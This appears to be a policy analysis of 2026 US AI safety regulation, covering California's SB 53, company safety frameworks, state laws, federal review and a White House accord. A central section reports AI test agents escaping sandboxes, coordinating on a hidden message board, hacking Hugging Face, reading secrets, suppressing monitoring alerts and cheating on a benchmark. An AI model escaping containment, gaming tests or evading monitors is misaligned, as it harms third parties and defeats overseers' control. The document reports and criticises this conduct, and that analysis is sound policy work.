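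SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53. The gap concerns dangers that break no law. For example, SB 53 does not protect a software engineer outside the safety team who reports a reckless but lawful decision.

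Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers, so one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

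### The company writes the rule it has to obey

For large developers, at least, SB 53 has the five parts of an enforceable standard, but the company supplies most of the first part. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

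The statute lists ten topics and sets no minimum for any of them. For instance, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but one that hardly ever uses them could arguably comply by saying so. Moses points out that no California law sets a safety standard that frontier models must meet before release. Two companies with equally dangerous models can therefore have quite different legal duties. The one that promised more has more ways to break the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to change "we will" to "we may".

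A company can also loosen its framework later. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a developer drops a test from its framework on 1 March and releases a model without running it on 2 March, it has until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

Defenders of this approach reply that prescriptive rules would be worse. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules for the same reason. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own published framework risked criticism. Now the attorney general can sue it. The law also forbids large developers from making materially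 misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The criticism and the reply are both correct, but about different kinds of conduct.

| What a large developer does | Penalty under SB 53? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes no framework | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes a vague framework on all ten topics | Probably not | Yes |
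| Loosens its framework and publishes the change with a reason | No | Yes, up to 30 days later |
| Releases a model without publishing a required risk summary | Yes | Yes |
| Skips a promised internal test and keeps quiet | Yes | Only if an employee or a leak reveals it |

The law is weakest in the last row. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The statute doesn't require audits or give any agency the right to inspect a developer's tests. In the earlier calculation of when a safeguard pays, a $1 million fine made almost no difference, and the chance of detection mattered much more. Under SB 53, a missing document is almost certain to be detected. The whistleblower rules may slightly raise the chance of detecting a skipped test.

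### How companies revised their frameworks

Developers were loosening their frameworks before the law took effect. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that it no longer covered some attacks by sophisticated insiders.

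The largest change came after SB 53 was in force. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The Future of Life Institute recorded this among the weakened pledges in its index.

The critics are right that SB 53 would not have prevented any of these revisions. At most, it would have required the companies to publish them and give reasons, which they did anyway. The Midas Project and others were already tracking revisions without a law, which weakens any defense of SB 53 on the grounds that it lets everyone see the changes.

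The two companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it. If only the compliance document counts under SB 53, a company can keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one and drop them without even having to justify the change. The law would then turn only some of a company's guardrails into duties.

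But a compliance document isn't always the weaker one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI promised something extra in the new document. (Its headings use the term "systemic risk", which comes from EU law, so OpenAI seems to have written it for European regulators as well.)

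### The allegation that OpenAI skipped its own risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model in the four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each, with different safeguards for each tier. Nolan and Forlini found no such tiers in the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases since May (the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September). None of the reports had a section corresponding to any of the four categories.

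OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis for how it manages severe risks, and that the newer document explains how the company's practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

This is a reasonable defence for cyber risk, because OpenAI assessed the danger and published the result, though under a different scheme. It is weaker for loss of control, one of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53, if the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover that risk. The omission was also awkward for OpenAI, which had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment.

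If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have followed the framework but failed to publish the summary of results that SB 53 requires with each new model. To rebut both claims, OpenAI would have to show that its published evaluations amount to the promised assessments, or that the framework describes its practices without making promises. The missing tier for harmful manipulation is a weaker basis for a case, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

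The law doesn't explain how to count violations, but the possible fine is small either way. If each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could be fined up to $3 million for three releases. If each missing tier counts separately, the maximum is $12 million (3 releases × 4 tiers × $1 million).

The earlier dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much a company gains from drafting its own rule. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate alone for long periods, and it believed the model lacked that ability. It had included this clarification in the model's safety report. OpenAI therefore wrote an unclear rule and then explained its meaning when the answer affected a release. A court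 would not have to accept that explanation. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a company's failure to follow its framework.

The September complaint, on the other hand, supports the case for publication. A small non-profit could find the alleged breach by comparing two sets of public documents, without a leak or inspection, and a government official could act on what it found. By the end of that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The state has also sued OpenAI.

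### Amendments, and the laws in New York and Illinois

SB 53 appears unchanged, since Moses's list of California's AI safety laws, dated 17 November 2026, shows no amendment to it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives 30 September as the governor's deadline for signing this year's bills. A bill that passes in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent.

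California passed two related laws in September. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that check AI systems for safety. If someone sues a developer over harm, a court can take such a check into account, but the check doesn't decide the case. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, with rules on their independence. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom described SB 813 as a way to get objective reviews of AI models and asked officials for ideas on making independent checks compulsory.

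The resulting recommendations, which are still proposals, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them as steps towards mandatory safety standards. They include a "kill switch" to halt dangerous releases, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Even OpenAI, which benefits from the present law, has asked California to go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

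New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, who compare the two laws for IAPP, describe them as the first state laws to impose transparency and accountability on frontier developers. The RAISE Act is stricter in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. But it has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and like SB 53 it requires no independent audits.

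Illinois, which passed its own law in mid-2026, requires the kind of outside check that California rejected in SB 1047. It was the third state to adopt the model of company-written frameworks, and its addition weakens the suspicion that such frameworks permanently limit regulation. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice, though it warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

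### The Carnegie study of the first year

*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), examines how California should implement SB 53. The researchers found that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had become documented problems within a year. AI models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. The researchers expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

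Singer and colleagues defend the law as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. This is a more careful version of the bridge argument, because the temporary measure is itself a law and serves a specific purpose until the next one.

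It is too early to say whether SB 53 is doing that job. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised summaries of them until January 2027, when the attorney general's summaries of whistleblower reports also start. For now, public evidence on compliance comes mostly from companies' own documents and from groups that read them closely.

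The study highlights several decisions the state must make early: which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The required level of detail bears directly on the law's main weakness. If the state accepts general statements of intent, a company will rarely break its framework, because the framework will contain few specific commitments. Requiring stated thresholds and named tests would let outsiders check the company's conduct against them.

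Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. They say that efforts to govern advanced AI should not end with SB 53.

Under SB 53, government bodies mostly receive documents that the companies wrote, and the Act gives none of them anything like the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant. The description of this "trust but verify" approach as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims is therefore generous.

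Several of the people behind the study have ties to the law or to the companies it regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the group that proposed "trust but verify" in 2025 and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is now at OpenAI. Their experience makes the practical advice more useful, but they are not the most detached judges of whether the approach is sound.

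The advice on incident reporting already had a test case when the study came out. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

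## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: internal controls fail and the law catches up

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI took about a week to notice.

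The main public account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which is quite candid about the company's mistakes. OpenAI had monitoring software that would probably have caught the agents in time, but it did not run it on these tests.

### How the agents got out

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In many of the sandboxes involved, the agents were not supposed to have internet access or to communicate with each other. But they could install software through an internal package service, which had its own internet connection. The agents found ways to use this service to leave each other notes and to reach the internet.

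OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give these dates:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves the first note, asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** An agent reaches the internet. Late that month an internal team notices the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.
- **26–27 June:** Agents gain administrator access to the package service. A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace it to the agents but decide that the test can continue.
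- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity crashes the service. The security team rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the notes, and testing resumes. By 8 July the agents are back on the internet and have a new message board.
- **10–12 July:** The agents find login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, exploit previously unknown software flaws, and spread through the company's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the breach.
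- **19–21 July:** An alert about OpenAI's own network leads its staff to the agents. They make the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admits its role the next day.

The agents had already hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after somebody had notified the FBI.

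The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account on another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

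All this was an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

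Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". Another recognised that it had no authorisation and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". Training a model to refuse is also a guardrail, and here it worked for some agents but not others.

### Which controls failed

OpenAI had several layers of protection, and they failed for different reasons.

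| Control | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keeping agents off the internet and away from each other | Agents combined unknown flaws in the package service to get out |
| Customer-facing safeguards | Discouraging or blocking harmful actions | OpenAI did not apply them to these tests |
| Reasoning monitors | Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | OpenAI did not run them on these tests |
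| Staff response | Stopping a dangerous test | Staff let the test continue in June, and those in charge in July did not grasp what the message board meant |

OpenAI left off the customer-facing safeguards because it wanted to measure its models' full abilities, and a model that refuses to hack doesn't reveal how well it can hack. OpenAI could still have used monitoring software to read the models' reasoning, because monitoring doesn't restrict what the models do.

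OpenAI later estimated how much the missing layers would have helped. The instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. The monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI based the estimate for the monitors on the system as it stood in August, which may have been better than the one available in July. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test in June.

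In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published its first assessment of a specific incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with what models can do. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards designed today may then fail against agents that understand them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty as reassurance.

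In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". They would rather rely on established corporate liability.

OpenAI's account gives both sides some support. People decided to leave the monitors off and to let the test continue in June, and a well-run company could have decided differently without any new science. But the security team rebuilt the compromised service in July, and the agents got through the new one almost immediately. Better management would probably have stopped this incident earlier, though it might not be enough against more capable agents.

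Outsiders have examined only part of the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, but the period it covers starts after the missed warnings in May and June and ends before OpenAI discovered the breach. The independent review therefore concentrated on the agents' behaviour, and the public depends mostly on OpenAI and journalists to learn what the company's managers did.

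### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the breach, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

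OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese-language summary of the Times report. His reply doesn't really answer the employees' complaint that they had raised a concern and nothing had changed.

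The emails matter more than the general worries that can usually be found in a large company after a disaster, because they contained a specific warning about the control that later proved to be missing, and the warning reached people who could act on it. By the employees' account, the executives did not act because of the release schedule. An internal control is weak if the people who can override it are also responsible for shipping the product.

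OpenAI's relations with its safety staff have since got worse. In early October it fired three employees, who said it was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute may make other employees slower to send the next warning.

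### What OpenAI did voluntarily

After the breach, OpenAI took several costly steps that no AI law required.

| Step | When | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that its agents were responsible | 21 July | Hugging Face had already announced the breach |
| Paused much of its model development | About two weeks in summer | OpenAI decided when to resume |
| Quarantined the model mainly responsible | After the breach | OpenAI had never meant to release it |
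| Published a technical report | 26 August | Outside reviewers covered seven days |
| Made monitoring compulsory in more training and testing | By 26 August | No outsider enforces it |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September | OpenAI can still release a later version |

OpenAI did considerably more than the minimum. It admitted its role within a day of discovering it and published evidence against itself, including its decision in June to let the test continue. It also now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied that rule in June, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face's servers.

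OpenAI's disclosure may also have done some good by encouraging other companies to be open. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. It's not clear whether OpenAI's example influenced them, but a company probably finds such an admission easier after another company has made one.

The pause shows both how much self-governance can achieve and how much it depends on the company. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the general pause in model development lasted two weeks. The largest training run stayed on hold longer. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that it wanted more evidence about its models' behaviour before going ahead with that run. Two days later it restarted a large run it had paused, apparently the same one, and said the new safety and security requirements were in place. That may well have been true, but OpenAI did not need agreement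 from anyone outside the company to restart the run.

At the end of September, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced model and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A company loses much more by giving up a finished product than by publishing a principle, so giving one up is better evidence that the company takes a risk seriously.

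A pause by one company also doesn't bind its rivals. Days before OpenAI announced in August that it was holding back some work, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so neither had much reason to fall behind. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had published a letter about this problem, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Both men wanted governments involved even though they were well placed to slow down their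 own companies.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had struggled in internal tests to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the Axios report, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, adds that staff accused managers of putting the race for better technology ahead of safety.

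Staff were also debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model. Anthropic likewise told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

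This is a weakness in any guardrail or law that takes effect mainly when a model is released. Holding back a dangerous model is often cautious, but the company's staff may still run it on networks connected to the rest of the world, and outsiders then know less about it than about a released product.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had been killed or injured, so the law would probably have required a report only under its exception for models that deceive their developer. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the state would also have had to conclude that they had deceived the company and made a catastrophe materially more likely. The state said the incident fell below the threshold.

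Scott Wiener told Pho that he should have kept to his original bill, SB 1047. His argument is stronger for the bill's yearly outside audit than for its liability provisions. The audit might have helped, because an auditor could have asked which tests ran without monitors. But the bill's power to sue was aimed at serious harm, and a court might not have counted the theft of four code repositories as such.

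On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

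The breach had made the gap in the law obvious, since OpenAI's disclosure had been voluntary. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to close the gap, because it had just taken on expensive monitoring that its rivals could skip, and a law would make them pay for it too. This motive doesn't count against the proposal. A company that has adopted a costly safeguard can become a useful ally for legislators, which is one of the more believable ways a guardrail could become an enforceable standard.

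But OpenAI's proposal would also let it influence what the standard covers. The proposal defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition, but the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure does not, although it may be more worrying to anyone concerned about losing control of AI. A developer could have an agent loose in its own network for weeks and have no serious incident to monitor for, as long as the agent didn't threaten anyone else's data. OpenAI's separate request for stronger cybersecurity would partly address this gap.

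### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general also turned to existing law. Alabama's subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

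The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing models in a way that puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive because it was developing models that disobeyed instructions, deceived their monitors and attacked other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), he described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", though press reports of the suit don't explain what the other 79 were.

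Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties, and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

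OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. But that is a better reason to sue more companies than to sue none. It also doesn't rebut the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public.

The deception claim matters for voluntary commitments in general, because a consumer protection law can penalise a company for misleading promises. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them, because a developer that had never mentioned safety would be harder to sue on this ground.

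Disclosure has a similar problem. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, as well as an OpenAI research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. Bonta was right to use this evidence, but other companies will have noticed that OpenAI's openness helped the state build its case. Under the current rules, a company may be better off keeping quiet, so a legal duty to report such problems would help.

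Private lawsuits could add to the cost. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, expects that if OpenAI is sued for harm its agents caused, the ignored emails will be the main exhibit and punitive damages will be high. But private plaintiffs normally have to show a loss. Hugging Face could point to its clean-up costs, while most of its users would have trouble proving they lost anything. The public nuisance claim avoids this problem because the attorney general can sue over a danger to the public as a whole.

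### Penalties after harm and requirements before it

The case for relying on lawsuits is that nobody has to foresee the harm. No legislator had to predict that agents would use a package service as a message board, and the suit came only four months after the breach. A rule written in advance could easily have missed the problem. If California had only required developers to test hacking models in a sandbox, OpenAI could have said it complied, because it had tested and validated its sandbox.

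But a penalty that comes only after harm has to be very large to change a company's behaviour beforehand. Suppose that a safeguard costs $50 million, that skipping it causes an incident 5% of the time, and that outsiders trace 80% of incidents back to the company. The chance of paying for the omission is then:

0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

The safeguard is worth its cost only if the company expects to lose at least $50 million ÷ 0.04 = $1.25 billion when it is caught. If the law requires the safeguard in advance and an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing that it is missing, a loss of $50 million ÷ 0.5 = $100 million is enough, because the inspector doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong.

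These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results is typical of accidents that are rare and severe. The gap would be smaller if incidents were common, and they may be, since Bonta counts 80. After a catastrophe, even a huge fine wouldn't undo the deaths. SB 53's $1 million fines are too small in either case. An order to give up profits could be large enough, which is one reason the California suit may influence other developers more than SB 53 does.

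Brandt School's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox* argues that regulators should set minimum standards in advance for isolating test networks and controlling their outgoing traffic, just as building codes require fire doors however well the occupants behave. This seems right for the package service, whose internet connection was a risk whatever the agents intended. The standards would also need a rule about monitoring, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about and no inspector could have checked for. Under such a rule, an inspector could check whether the monitors are on and who has the authority to stop a test.

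The lawsuit could produce such requirements. If Bonta wins the court order he seeks, OpenAI will have to change how it develops models before the next accident, under a judge's supervision. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could go on testing their agents as before.

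## Washington in 2026: voluntary review, export controls and the White House accord

Federal rules could also bind OpenAI's rivals. In 2026, without a new law from Congress, the Trump administration invited developers to submit new models for review, forced one of them to withdraw two models, and then signed a safety accord with six companies.

### Executive Order 14409

At the start of June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let federal agencies assess the abilities and risks of frontier models before release. A developer can hand over a model up to 30 days before its trusted partners get it. According to Liu, the order explicitly forbids mandatory licences or permits, and it limits the window to 30 days because a longer one might slow American innovation.

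The reviewers are national security agencies, and they mainly want to review the models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order doesn't let them approve or block a launch. A developer can skip the review, or take part and ignore the findings, without breaking any rule.

The order was still a change of direction. The administration had shifted federal attention away from AI safety and turned the government's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Liu describes the new scheme as the first federal review framework for frontier models. Some people in the industry called it a sensible first attempt, while critics called it toothless.

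A group led by the National Security Agency was responsible for writing the detailed framework. De Mooy (2026) criticised its secrecy in August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test. It is harder to see the harm in publishing how many models the government had reviewed and whether any developer had changed a model as a result. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the review has improved safety.

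### How export controls made the review less voluntary

On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The executive order gave officials no right to refuse permission, but after 12 June every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market. A cautious developer would therefore submit its next model for the "voluntary" review and wait until officials seemed satisfied.

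One forced withdrawal and one limited release hardly amount to a system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to go slowly. But a threat can work even when it is rarely used, as INPO's rare referrals of nuclear plants to their regulator showed.

The possible cost to a developer is also far above the $1 million fines in California's SB 53. Suppose that two withdrawn models had been earning $20 million a day. Over 19 days, the company would lose:

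19 × $20 million = $380 million

The real loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's older models, and larger if they left for a rival and stayed there.

So the government had an enforcer and a severe penalty but no published requirement. A developer in June could not look up how capable a model had to be before the Commerce Department would act, or which safeguards the department would accept. The developer's least risky course was to keep officials happy, which may or may not involve making models safer.

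This is close to an objection from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. He thinks guardrails on the government are as urgent as guardrails on the companies.

People who want much stricter AI regulation have reason to share that worry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman". When an administration stops the products of a company its supporters dislike, both outsiders and a developer that has done nothing dangerous need a written standard for judging whether the administration was responding to a danger or to a political opponent.

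### The accord of 29 September

By September, several leading developers had admitted that their models had hacked outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a short document called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House's later statement lists as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this one, though Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch for the accord.

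*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies "should" establish when they train and deploy frontier models. The companies added deadlines in December.

| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
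| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is a sensible design, and it addresses some of what went wrong at OpenAI. The controls apply during training as well as after release, whereas the June review takes place shortly before release. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late. The board committee could help with warnings like those from OpenAI's employees, because the people who check the controls would report to directors who don't run the launch.

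But the independence of those directors will vary. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who press him too hard. The auditor's independence is also uncertain, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law requires the auditors of listed companies to register with a public oversight board that inspects their work. AI auditing has no equivalent, and California's register of AI auditors doesn't open until 2029. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on what its headline calls the "giant loophole" in the accord. The question is a good one, even though Desai's firm sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules on who may audit.

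How much an auditor can find also depends on access. An auditor who sees only the finished product can't tell whether monitors were running during internal tests. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, don't specify how much a company has to show auditors.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments on oversight but less far on openness. The 2023 commitments did not specify who would audit the companies, while under the accord each company is supposed to have an auditor. But the 2023 signatories also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, which allowed Wang and colleagues to score some of their conduct from public documents. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board. Published accounts of the accord mention no duty to release the findings or send them to a regulator, so by 2028 researchers might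 know that all six companies have auditors but not know what any of the audits found.

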